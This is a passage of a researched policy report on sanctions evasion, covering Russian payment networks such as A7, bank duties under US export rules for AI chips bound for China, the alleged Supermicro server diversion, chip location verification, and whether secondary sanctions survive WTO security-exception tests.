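The Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal (2026) reported in July that trading in A7A5 had fallen by 96% after American and European sanctions on exchanges. That is hard to reconcile with FinCEN's total of $179 billion by June. If just over $100 billion passed through the token in its first year, as the same outlet says, more than $70 billion must have followed in the next five months. Either the fall came very late or the two counts use different methods. Even if trading did collapse, payments to suppliers would not necessarily fall, because subagents can also pay from ordinary bank accounts.

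The proposed American rule targets those accounts. It would apply to subagents as a group, so A7 could not escape it by registering another shell company, although banks would have to recognise the new company as a subagent. The Treasury proposed the rule as part of its campaign against Iran. It said that one subagent had received nearly $140 million while working with participants in Iran's shadow fleet of tankers, and that another had sent about $1.6 million to a company linked to Iranian weapons procurement.

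The Russian government has since drawn closer to A7. By mid-October, Russian officials had joined its supervisory council. President Putin called the service "completely transparent" and fully compliant with international law, according to *A7, el sistema de pago ruso que es imposible de bloquear* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster RT en Español.

### The cost of a $1 million order

No source tracks delays or commissions consistently over time. The 18-day average is from spring 2024, and STT Logistics' estimate of fees of up to 15–20% is from late 2026.

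Peutherer cites research estimating the total cost of trading with Russia outside SWIFT at $10–30 billion a year, a sizeable part of it brokers' fees. That is 1–4% of Russia's total foreign trade, which was about $700 billion in 2025. If importers bore the whole cost, it would be roughly 4–11% of their spending on foreign goods. Fees of 3% and 10% therefore reasonably illustrate a moderate case and a bad one.

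Suppose a Russian importer wants parts that a Chinese seller's other customers could buy for $1 million. The importer pays the agent's fee on the actual invoice, which includes any price premium:

| Premium on the goods | Invoice | 3% fee | 10% fee | Total with 10% fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000,000 | $30,000 | $100,000 | $1,100,000 |
| 50% | $1,500,000 | $45,000 | $150,000 | $1,650,000 |
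| 300% | $4,000,000 | $120,000 | $400,000 | $4,400,000 |

Russia paid an average premium of 300% for Chinese war-critical goods in 2025. At that rate, goods normally priced at $1 million cost an extra $3 million, and even the higher fee adds only $400,000. Premiums on chips were smaller, so the fee is a larger share of the extra cost. The premium and the fee can also overlap, because a seller who expects trouble with the bank may charge more to allow for it.

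Waiting costs the importer less than the fees. If the importer borrows $1 million at 19% a year, the Russian central bank's main rate in September 2024, an 18-day delay costs about $9,400 in interest, or 0.9%. A rejected payment could do more harm if the supplier sells the parts to someone else in the meantime.

### Do the workarounds defeat the sanctions?

There is a good case that restricted buyers still find ways to pay when banks refuse. Chinese exports to Russia grew by more than 20% in the first half of 2026, and American chips made that winter were in a Russian drone by August. Grinex quickly replaced Garantex. Ilia Shumanov, who investigates sanctions evasion for corporate clients, told Peutherer that payment systems were "one or two years ahead of regulators".

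Wiśniewska judges sanctions by a more modest standard. She argues that the West cannot close every channel but can limit evasion, raise its cost and lengthen delivery times. By that standard, the pressure on banks has had some success, since Russian importers pay for intermediaries they would not otherwise need.

By this standard, almost any cost could count as success. A better test is whether the cost stops the purchases that the sanctions were meant to prevent. If the foreign parts in a drone normally cost $500, a 10% fee adds $50, and no arms manufacturer will cancel a drone over that. But the same fee would take the entire profit of a shop that imports kettles at a 10% margin. The burden therefore falls most heavily on small civilian importers, who are not the main target. Arms manufacturers may even get better service, because their own specialist bank helped to create A7.

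The record is mixed on whether forcing payments into fewer channels makes them easier to attack. Sanctions did serious damage to VTB's Shanghai branch, but A7 claimed to be processing more than 2,000 transactions a day five months after the United States first sanctioned it. A7's subagents are easy to replace one at a time, so a rule against all of them is more promising than sanctioning more of them by name. Concentration does help investigators, because a bank that identifies one subagent can check who else has been paying it and whom it pays.

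These routes suit ordinary chips better than AI processors. A7's transactions average around $125,000, so a $400,000 order of microcontrollers would take three or four, while a $66 million order of AI processors would take more than 500. Larger transfers are possible, as the subagent that received nearly $140 million shows, but they give a bank more reason to ask questions. A 10% fee on $66 million would be $6.6 million, which a buyer like Sberbank could easily afford if it found a seller.

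## Do bank restrictions limit China's access to AI chips?

Bank restrictions probably do very little to limit China's access to AI chips. The United States controls exports of the chips themselves, and it does not appear to have penalised any third-country bank for financing their sale to China. Threatening banks with sanctions, as it did over Russia, might catch some smuggling, because the payments are large and often in dollars. But in the best-documented case, prosecutors say the money passed through New York, where banks already had to obey American law, and the servers still reached China.

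### What China can buy legally

Since October 2022, sellers have needed a licence from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send advanced AI chips to China, and for most of that time BIS reviewed applications with a presumption of denial. In January 2026 it moved to case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's more powerful B200 does not.

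The exporter must certify that the United States has enough supply and that the buyer has safeguards against remote use by others, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. An independent American laboratory must also test the chips. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that BIS still presumes refusal when the chips would reach China from a third country. A dealer in Singapore therefore has little chance of getting a licence to sell an H200 to a Chinese company, even though Nvidia might get one for the same chip. To be sold lawfully, the chips must go from the factory in Taiwan to the United States, which charges a 25% import duty, and then to China.

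On 19 November 2026 BIS extended the controls to computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Under Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide a significant amount of computing power to a company with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12,000,000, at one site or across linked sites. An H100 or H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly

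12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

That is less than 1% of the 100,000 H100s in xAI's first Colossus cluster. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for a social media feed. It also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, unless the recipient belongs to an American company.

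The Chinese government now restricts access to AI chips too. Washington approved ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. It has since stopped shipping them without explaining why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large-scale imports. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so these chips appear to have already cleared US export controls. Even when Beijing allowed purchases, ByteDance and Tencent had to keep most of their US-licensed allowances outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

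### When a bank breaks the export rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can already act against a bank over an AI chip without a Treasury sanctions order. General Prohibition 10, a long-standing export rule, forbids anyone from financing or servicing a controlled item if they know that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. It applies to both foreign and American banks. In October 2024, BIS explained how it expects banks to comply (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024).

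"Knowledge" of a violation includes awareness that one is highly probable, and BIS can infer knowledge when a bank deliberately avoids the facts. If a bank in Singapore discovers that a customer sent H100s to Shenzhen without a licence, it is prohibited from lending against those chips or handling payment for their resale in any currency.

BIS recommends different checks at different times:

- **Before accepting a customer**, and regularly afterwards, a bank should compare its name with BIS's lists of restricted parties and with trade data on companies that have shipped CHP goods to Russia. If there is a match, the bank should find out whether the customer exports controlled goods and ask it to certify that it has adequate controls.
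- **While processing a payment**, a bank generally doesn't have to screen for export violations. The exception is a cross-border payment that probably relates to an export. BIS recommends checking the names in it against a narrower set of lists, which includes military-intelligence bodies and some companies on the Entity List. The bank should hold a matching payment until it can establish that the export is lawful.
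- **After a payment**, a bank should look for red flags, such as a customer who refuses to identify the end user, a company that shares an address with a listed party, or a last-minute change in the payment's route. If the bank cannot resolve the problem, it should refuse further business with the parties involved.

A bank can therefore process the first payment for a smuggled shipment without breaking the rule, if it had no reason to suspect smuggling. After a bank reports a suspicious transaction, BIS may give it enough information to establish that a violation occurred, and the bank must then stop financing the items involved.

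The trade data that BIS recommends is much less useful for China than for Russia, because a Malaysian company that sends AI servers to Shanghai may never have sold microcontrollers to Russia.

| | General Prohibition 10 | Executive Order 14114 |
|---|---|---|
| Goods covered | Items subject to US export rules | Any goods, if the transaction involves Russia's military-industrial base |
| Must the bank know? | Yes | No |
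| Legal duty on a foreign bank | Yes | None |
| Penalty | Fine or prosecution | Loss of US accounts, or full blocking |
| Can it apply to AI chips for China? | Yes | Only if the transaction also involves Russia |

Global Trade Review's *US puts banks in crosshairs of export control regime* gives the maximum fine as $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction. A bank that knowingly financed $500 million of smuggled servers could therefore be fined up to $1 billion. But a foreign bank with no American branch could ignore a fine more easily than the loss of its dollar accounts.

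Paul Weiss' *Commerce's BIS Issues Guidance to Financial Institutions on Export Control Compliance* describes the guidance as apparently the first formal sign that BIS might act directly against banks. BIS had taken no publicly known action of this kind when the guidance appeared, and it does not seem to have taken any since. In February 2026 it fined an American manufacturer, Applied Materials, about $252 million over chipmaking equipment for China. That month the Treasury proposed to cut off a Swiss bank, MBaer, but that case concerned Russia, Iran and Venezuela, according to Institute for Financial Integrity's *Sanctions and Export Controls Update* (2026).

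### The Supermicro case

On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed charges accusing three people connected with Supermicro, an American server manufacturer, of conspiring to send servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China. The three are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Supermicro is not a defendant and says the three deceived it.

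The alleged scheme depended on a company in Southeast Asia that prosecutors call Company-1. U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* gives this account:

1. Brokers found customers in China, and Liaw and Chang had Company-1 order the servers as if for its own use.
2. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1.
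3. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.
4. The defendants filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas to show to auditors. Before a visit by Commerce Department inspectors, Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to move serial-number labels onto the replicas.

Company-1 allegedly bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million of them went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. At about $260,000 each, the price Russian buyers paid for servers from India, $510 million would buy nearly 2,000 servers with close to 16,000 processors. The real number may be lower because newer chips cost more. By comparison, Russia's largest known purchase was about 8,900 processors over five months.

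According to the indictment, Company-1's payments passed through financial institutions in the Southern District of New York (*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, 2026). This helps prosecutors establish that a New York court can hear the case. They do not accuse any bank of wrongdoing.

A New York bank would have seen little more than a technology company in Southeast Asia paying a well-known American manufacturer for servers. None of BIS's red flags clearly fits that payment. If Company-1 was in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, the sale probably needed no licence at the time. If the bank had asked for proof that Company-1 could use so many servers, it might have received the same false data-centre leases that the defendants allegedly gave to Supermicro's compliance staff.

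Company-1's own bank was in a better position because it could compare the purchases with the rest of the company's finances. $2.5 billion buys about 9,600 servers at $260,000 each. They would draw about 96 megawatts at 10 kilowatts per server, and a year's electricity would cost more than $80 million at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A genuine data-centre company would pay that bill, or pay rent to a landlord who did, and would earn its money back over years by renting out the servers. A company that resold the servers would have no such bills and would receive large sums from brokers shortly before or after each order.

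These signs would still not be proof, because the servers in a new data centre may not be running yet, and a company can divide its accounts among several banks. The Justice Department also did not explain in its announcement how the Chinese customers paid Company-1. They may have paid the brokers in yuan, in which case China might not have appeared in the bank's records.

Gerut describes a fake property company in Tampa, Florida, that was allegedly a front for sending 400 Nvidia A100s to China through Thailand and Malaysia. Any bank that knew what the company was buying could have asked why a property business needed data-centre chips. In another case, prosecutors allege that three people used a false buyer in Thailand to try to order 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023. A company's compliance checks stopped that purchase, and a later attempt to buy 500 servers also failed.

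### The case for threatening banks

AI chips are in some ways a better target for bank sanctions than microcontrollers, because few companies make them and the payments are very large. The Russian network A7 averages about $125,000 per payment. At that size, buying the $510 million of servers that allegedly went to China in a few weeks would take more than 4,000 payments. Small front companies could not easily hide that much money.

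The intermediaries are often in Singapore, Malaysia or Hong Kong, where large banks depend on dollars and so have much to lose from sanctions. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats want records of another suspected diversion through Singapore. A threat of secondary sanctions would give banks there a stronger reason to ask where a customer's money came from, because ignorance would no longer be a defense.

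The January rule would help banks separate lawful purchases from smuggling. Since a licensed H200 normally has to come from the United States, a Singapore dealer who sells one to a Chinese customer is very probably breaking the rules. Under the November rule, many buyers in Singapore and Malaysia now need a licence for their own chips, and a bank can ask for a copy before lending them the money.

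BIS has argued for involving banks on the grounds that "every export – every single one – has a related financial transaction" (quoted by MassPoint). That is nearly true, but a bank may not be able to recognise the transaction. In the Supermicro case, the banks in New York were already subject to American law, so a new threat to foreign banks would have added nothing at that stage. It could have helped only by making Company-1's bank or the brokers' banks more suspicious.

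### The case against

China's four largest state banks are the four largest banks in the world by assets. Cutting one off from dollars would disrupt American importers and banks everywhere, so a threat to do so is hard to believe. A smaller bank would be easier to punish, but its customers could then move to one that is too large to punish.

The Russian precedent is also weaker than it looks, because ICBC gave up little by refusing Russian importers. Refusing Alibaba or Tencent would be much harder, since they are large domestic customers in an industry that the Chinese government wants to promote. ICBC would gain more from keeping them as customers and would also see punishment as less likely.

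China can retaliate, too. In February 2026, its Commerce Ministry imposed export controls on 20 Japanese entities and put another 20 on a watch list, according to the Institute for Financial Integrity. The Chinese government can also order companies not to comply with foreign sanctions, which would force a Chinese bank to violate either the order or the sanctions.

Threatening banks with secondary sanctions could also stop purchases that Washington has approved. Ten Chinese companies are allowed to buy H200s, and Chinese companies can buy less powerful chips without the same restrictions. A bank that does not understand the performance limits might refuse to handle any of these purchases. Alberto Almaraz, a trade compliance specialist, told Global Trade Review that "bankers are not engineers". Banks might also drop some customers or leave risky countries.

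Rented computing is the hardest case for a bank. ByteDance can pay a data centre in Malaysia for computing time without any chip crossing the Chinese border, and the bank sees a monthly fee for a service. At an illustrative $2 per chip per hour, renting 760 H100s would cost about $1.1 million a month, so a much larger fee might suggest that the data centre needs a licence. But the payment would not reveal whether ByteDance was training a language model or doing something the rule exempts, such as recommending videos. A customer could also spread its rentals across several unlinked data centres.

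The Treasury could have threatened banks, but it helped to restrict data centres through the November rule instead. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. The research firm SemiAnalysis has since counted $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud business, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Some of those deals may have failed for other reasons, but the figure suggests that the rule affected rented computing within weeks.

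SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China despite export controls. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server and cooling, that is equivalent to about a million H100s, which is within Epoch AI's range for smuggling through 2025. The case for involving banks therefore depends on whether they could detect smuggling that other checks have missed.

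### Following the money or the chip

| Who or what checks | What the check can observe | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Payer, payee, amounts, and the customer's other income and bills | The chip's model, location and user |
| Seller | Model, serial number, delivery address and stated purpose | Resale, false documents |
| Government inspector | Equipment present on the day of the visit | Replicas, later moves |
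| Location verification | Roughly where a working chip is | Who uses it remotely |
| Data-centre operator | Who rents the chips, and how many | The real customer behind a front company |

Sellers know the most at the time of sale, and their compliance staff have stopped at least one large order. But sellers have a financial interest in approving sales. Supermicro's compliance team put holds on Company-1's shipments, and prosecutors say Liaw and Chang had the holds removed. A bank's staff do not report to the seller's managers, so a check by a bank could still be useful when the seller's employees are part of the scheme.

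Location verification tests the chip itself. The Chip Security Act, one of several export-control bills before Congress in May 2026, would require some form of it. In a common proposal, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond and have to go both ways, so

maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × delay in milliseconds.

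If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,000 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the response but cannot make the signal travel faster. This location check would fail if someone extracted the chip's secret key and put it in a device in Singapore, and it cannot cover older chips that lack the necessary feature.

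The replicas in Company-1's warehouse could not have responded to a location check, so location verification would have been a much better defence against that alleged trick than a review of payments. It would not help with rented computing, because a chip in Malaysia would correctly report its location while a company in Beijing used it. The data-centre operator is best placed to see who is using the chip.

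Banks would be more useful if they received the results of these other checks. Suppose a thousand chips sold to one company stop responding within weeks of delivery. BIS could tell the company's bank, which would give the bank the "knowledge" that General Prohibition 10 requires. The bank would then have to refuse to finance further dealings in those chips, and it would also have good reason to refuse to finance the company's next order.

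## Are secondary sanctions compatible with trade rules?

Whether secondary sanctions are compatible with trade rules depends mostly on the conflict behind them. Under the tests that World Trade Organization (WTO) panels have applied since 2019, the United States could probably defend closing the accounts of a Turkish bank that handled payments for Russian missile parts. It would have much more trouble defending the same penalty against a Malaysian bank over AI chips for China. But no panel appears to have ruled on secondary sanctions, and the United States can block a ruling against it by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which is currently unable to hear appeals.

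Suppose a Turkish bank moves money from a Russian missile manufacturer to an Istanbul distributor of microcontrollers, and a Malaysian bank finances a dealer who sends Nvidia H100s to a Chinese AI company. The US Treasury then forbids US banks to hold correspondent accounts for either bank. Both cases are invented, and the real action against a Turkish bank in September 2026 concerned Iran. Only governments can bring WTO complaints, so Turkey or Malaysia would have to act for its bank. A panel would normally ask whether the penalty broke a trade obligation, and then whether an exception excused it.

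### Goods or services?

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods. Article I requires each member to give products from, or bound for, any other member the best treatment it gives to like products of any country. Article XI forbids restrictions on imports or exports other than duties and similar charges, which rules out most bans, quotas and restrictive licences. An American licence requirement for chips bound for China clearly falls under Article XI. Closing a bank account is harder to bring under it, because an account is not a product and the Turkish distributor's chips may never enter or leave the United States.

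Turkey could reply that the penalty still restricts its exports to Russia, and that Article XI does not specify whose trade must be restricted. In *Secondary Sanctions*, Ruys and Ryngaert (2020) take this argument seriously but doubt that it would succeed. Every Article XI ruling they know of concerned goods entering or leaving the country that imposed the restriction. They think a complaint would be stronger if the United States banned a company's own products as punishment for its trade elsewhere. Full blocking could have that effect on an electronics manufacturer, but not on a bank, which sells no goods.

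The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) fits better because it covers banking. But it mainly protects foreign sellers, and here the US bank sells the correspondent account and the Turkish bank buys it. Turkey would therefore have to identify a service its bank sells to customers in the United States, such as loans or transfers, and show that the bank cannot sell it without the account.

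Three GATS articles could then apply. Article XVI protects market access only in sectors that a member has listed in its schedule of commitments. According to Ruys and Ryngaert, the American schedule covers only the financial services named in a separate WTO understanding. For services sold into the United States from abroad, that understanding lists financial data and advice, but not deposits or transfers. Article XVI also forbids only certain limits, such as a cap on the number of suppliers or the value of their business. Ruys and Ryngaert think that excluding banks for what they did elsewhere can hardly count as a cap on numbers.

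Article XI of the GATS, which is unrelated to Article XI of the GATT, forbids restrictions on international payments connected with those same commitments. It also defers to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), whose members may not restrict payments for current trade without its approval. In 1952 the IMF's board created a simple procedure for restrictions imposed for security reasons:

1. The member notifies the IMF, if possible before the restriction starts and otherwise within 30 days.
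2. The IMF has 30 days to object.
3. If it does not object, the member may assume that it has approval.

The United States has notified the IMF of dozens of measures in this way, including its Iranian Financial Sanctions Regulations. The IMF seems never to have objected to a measure notified like this. It is unclear whether its silence also makes the measures permissible under the GATS, which makes an exception for restrictions on capital transactions at the IMF's "request". Ruys and Ryngaert think that silence is not a request, but no panel has ruled on this.

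Turkey's best claim is probably under Article II, which requires equal treatment of foreign services and suppliers even in sectors where a member has promised no access. The text of Executive Order 14114 treats banks from every third country alike, so Turkey would have to argue that the United States enforces it unequally, by punishing small banks in countries like Kyrgyzstan while sparing large Chinese ones. The United States would answer that it chose its targets by their conduct, and a panel would need evidence about the banks that were spared.

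The sanctions on Iranian oil were more vulnerable to this claim because they exempted banks based on whether their country had cut its purchases of that oil, rather than on the bank's own conduct.

### The security exception

If Turkey proved a breach, the United States would turn to the security exception. GATT Article XXI(b) permits "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in three circumstances:

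- The action relates to nuclear materials.
- It relates to the arms trade, or to trade in other goods that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment.
- The member takes it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

The services agreement has a nearly identical exception in Article XIV *bis*. Its military clause covers services supplied directly or indirectly to provision a military establishment, so it suits a case about a bank better than the GATT version does.

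The United States reads the words "which it considers" to mean that the state taking the action decides the whole question itself. In the *Integrated Executive Summary of the United States of America* (2021), filed by the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), it told a WTO panel that members had never agreed to legal review of such decisions. In January 2023 its ambassador said that "issues of national security cannot be reviewed in WTO dispute settlement".

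The WTO panels that have ruled on the security exception held that a panel can check whether one of the three circumstances it lists exists. If each state could decide that for itself, the list would exclude nothing. US treaty drafting gives this view some support. *Secondary Sanctions under General and Security Exceptions* (Vidigal and Challet, 2025) notes that the US trade agreements with Korea and Peru add a footnote requiring a tribunal to find that the exception applies whenever a party invokes it. The WTO agreements have no such footnote. The United States can reply that the footnote begins "for greater certainty", so it only confirms what the exception already meant.

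The first panel to interpret the exception, in the WTO's *Russia* (2019), devised a test that later cases have largely followed:

1. **Circumstance.** The panel decides for itself whether there was a war or emergency. An emergency means armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political or economic disputes do not qualify.
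2. **Interest.** The state must explain its essential security interest well enough to show that it is genuine. Such interests concern the basic functions of a state, such as protecting its territory and people from outside threats. The further the case is from armed conflict, the more specific the explanation must be.
3. **Connection.** The measure must not be implausible as a way to protect that interest. Beyond this, the state decides what is necessary.

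| Case | Measure | Emergency? | Result | Status of the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia: Traffic in Transit (2019) | Russian limits on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia to Central Asia | Yes | Justified | Adopted |
| Saudi Arabia: Intellectual Property (2020) | Obstacles to a Qatari broadcaster hiring Saudi lawyers | Yes | Justified | Not adopted, because the two countries ended the dispute |
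| The same | Failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster | Yes | Not justified | The same |
| US steel and aluminium (2022) | Tariffs of 25% and 10% | No | Not justified | Appealed by the United States |
| US origin marking (2022) | Requirement to label Hong Kong goods as Chinese | No | Not justified | Appealed by the United States |

The Saudi case shows that an emergency does not excuse everything a state does during it. The panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's stated policy of ending all contact with Qataris could explain why a Qatari company had trouble hiring a Saudi lawyer. But the pirate broadcaster was a Saudi company, and prosecuting it would not have required any contact with Qataris. The panel also noted that the piracy harmed copyright owners from countries that had no part in the quarrel.

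The two American cases raised the threshold for an emergency. The steel panel required a situation at least comparable to war in its effect on international relations, and did not think a worldwide glut of steel met that standard. The origin-marking panel looked for "a breakdown or near-breakdown in the relations between states" and did not find one in American objections to China's treatment of Hong Kong.

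### The Turkish bank

Turkey could hardly deny that there is a war. A panel had already found that an emergency existed between Russia and Ukraine in the years after 2014, well before the full-scale invasion. It is harder to say whether the security exception covers a measure that one country outside the conflict takes against a bank from another such country.

The United States would start with the text, which refers to action taken "in time of war" and doesn't require either side to be fighting in it. In its 2017 *Rosneft* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result under a different treaty. It held that Russia's actions in Ukraine could justify European sanctions on Russia, although no war directly affected EU territory. But that case concerned primary sanctions, and the court gave broad discretion to the EU's own Council, whose decision it was reviewing.

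The United States would also have to explain how the war threatens its own essential interests. It could cite its treaty commitment to defend NATO members that border Russia or Ukraine. Turkey would find that hard to dismiss because it belongs to NATO too.

Many legal scholars think secondary sanctions fail at the third step. Viterbo (2019), in *Extraterritorial sanctions and international economic law*, considers it "very unlikely" that a panel would accept them, because a target's trading partners pose only a remote threat to the sanctioning state. Ruys and Ryngaert compare secondary sanctions to countermeasures, the otherwise unlawful steps that a state may take in response to another state's wrongdoing. International law allows countermeasures only against the wrongdoer, so Russia's invasion of Ukraine would not justify countermeasures against Turkey. In 1982, GATT members decided that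 governments using the security exception should consider the interests of third parties.

Vidigal and Challet conclude more cautiously that an emergency with one state does not automatically excuse measures against others, so the United States would have to show how its action against the third country is connected to the emergency. It probably could for the Turkish bank, which handled payments for missile parts, not just for general trade with Russia. Closing the bank's accounts is a plausible way to interrupt that supply, and the panels have required only plausibility. In *The National Security Exception at the WTO*, Pinchis-Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis emphasise that the exception restricts when a state may act but does little to restrict which instruments it may use.

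The military clause offers a second defence, which applies regardless of who is at war with whom. A bank that pays for a missile manufacturer's microcontrollers arguably helps to supply a military establishment. But WTO rulings have so far interpreted only the emergency clause, so it is unclear how far the word "indirectly" in the military clause extends.

Both defences are weaker for a payment from Sberbank for shoes, which has also exposed the bank handling it to the risk of secondary sanctions since June 2024. The United States could argue that cutting off Sberbank weakens the Russian war economy as a whole, and a panel that required only a plausible argument might accept this. A stricter panel could treat the two kinds of payment differently. The Saudi panel drew a similar distinction when it accepted the security defence for measures that kept a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers,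 but rejected it for Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute the piracy of that broadcaster's content.

### The Malaysian bank

The United States would struggle at the first step because its relations with China, though tense, are hard to describe as a near-breakdown. The two governments talk and trade, and Washington has even licensed sales of H200s.

The best American argument would be that tension over Taiwan amounts to latent armed conflict, which is on the 2019 panel's list. That argument has some force, since a war over Taiwan could involve the United States directly. The licensed sales would still count against it at the third step. If the United States lets Chinese companies buy one advanced processor, it would have to explain why a Malaysian bank threatens its security by financing the sale of another, especially a less powerful one.

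The military clause would help the United States if the H100s went to a Chinese weapons laboratory. If the buyer were a video company such as ByteDance, the United States would need to argue that any advanced chip in China might indirectly serve the armed forces, and the same argument would extend the clause to steel, trucks and telephones.

The United States could fall back on the general exceptions in GATS Article XIV and GATT Article XX(d), which permit measures necessary to secure compliance with a member's own laws, as long as those laws are consistent with the trade agreements. The penalty on the bank would then be a way to enforce the export controls. But the United States would first have to show that the controls are lawful, and it would face a stricter necessity test. Malaysia could point to a milder alternative that already exists, a fine under General Prohibition 10.

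Malaysia has been in a similar dispute before. The United States banned shrimp from countries that did not require their fleets to protect sea turtles by American methods. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the ban, criticising above all its "intended and actual coercive effect" on other governments' policies, but accepted that a country may sometimes make market access depend on the exporting country's policies. Malaysia challenged the revised measure and lost, because the United States had by then tried in good faith to negotiate and accepted other ways of protecting turtles. A bank sanction might have a better chance under the general exceptions if the United States had first sought an agreement with Malaysia, and if banks could use their own methods to detect smuggled chips.

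### Two complaints without a ruling

The EU came close to testing secondary sanctions against WTO rules in 1996. The Helms-Burton Act, passed that year, let Americans whose property Cuba had confiscated sue foreign companies that used it, and barred those companies' executives from the United States. The United States blocked the EU's first request for a panel in October. WTO rules did not allow it to block the second, and *WTO Sets Panel on Helms-Burton Law* (Raghavan, 1996) reports that the panel was approved on 20 November. The United States relied on the security exception.

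The two sides settled in April 1997, three days before European officials were due to argue their case. The White House promised to ask Congress for the power to waive the visa ban, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S., Europeans Sidestep Trade Fight Over Cuba Sanctions*. The EU let the case lapse a year later. By then, the United States had repeatedly suspended the right to sue. According to European Sources Online, EU ambassadors were ready to complain again if Washington used the law against a European company. President Trump allowed the lawsuits to begin in 2019.

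Ruys and Ryngaert cite a literature survey that found a consensus that the panel would probably have ruled against the United States. But that ruling might not have helped the Turkish bank much, because Cuba posed little military threat to the United States by 1996 and the dispute concerned property and visas, not payments for weapons. The complaint is better evidence that a pending case can produce concessions, since the EU obtained waivers for its companies without a judgment.

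China's complaint of December 2022 concerns the export controls themselves. According to USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, China claims that the American rules on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment violate GATT Articles I, X and XI, along with provisions on services, investment and patents. The licence requirement makes the Article XI claim fairly straightforward, so a ruling would probably depend on the security exception.

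Taiwan and Russia asked to join the talks, with Taiwan citing its 26% share of global semiconductor revenue in 2021. USTR lists the case as pending and records no panel. China may have decided a ruling wasn't worth the effort, since the United States had already rejected any review of its security measures and could appeal if it lost.

### What a favourable ruling is worth

A panel report takes effect only when the WTO's members adopt it, which they do almost automatically unless a party appeals. The Appellate Body, which used to hear appeals, lost the ability to take new ones in December 2019 after the United States blocked the appointment of new members. In 2025, Vidigal and Challet still described it as not functioning. A government that loses can therefore keep the report from taking effect by appealing. Some members have agreed to use arbitration instead, but the United States has not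 joined them.

Turkey was one of four complainants that won WTO cases against US steel and aluminium tariffs in December 2022, more than four years after it complained. The panels recommended that the United States bring its tariffs into line with its obligations. The Hinrich Foundation's *Testing the limits of WTO security exceptions* recounts that the United States instead appealed "into the void" early the next year.

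A working Appellate Body would give the Turkish bank only limited help. If the United States lost and ignored the ruling, Turkey could ask for permission to retaliate, but only up to the value of the trade it had lost. For a small bank that might be a few million dollars a year. The money would not go to the bank, and WTO remedies do not normally compensate for past losses. The bank would also have lost its American accounts, and probably many of its customers, years before any judgment.

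### Jurisdiction and coercion

Customary international law, which is separate from the trade agreements, also limits the conduct a state may regulate. The state needs a substantial connection to that conduct, usually because it happened on the state's territory, involved its nationals or threatened its security. A payment in yuan from Moscow to Istanbul has little obvious connection to the United States.

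The United States argues that a secondary sanction regulates whose accounts banks in New York may hold, not the payment itself, and that the Turkish bank has no right to an account there. Ruys and Ryngaert accept this argument and consider such denials of access lawful in principle, unless a treaty prohibits them. States have long restricted access to their ports in the same way. In 2017 several Arab states closed theirs to Qatari ships and to any ship travelling to or from Qatar. Arab League countries have also boycotted foreign companies that deal with Israel. The United States passed laws against taking part in that boycott but did not call it a violation of international law.

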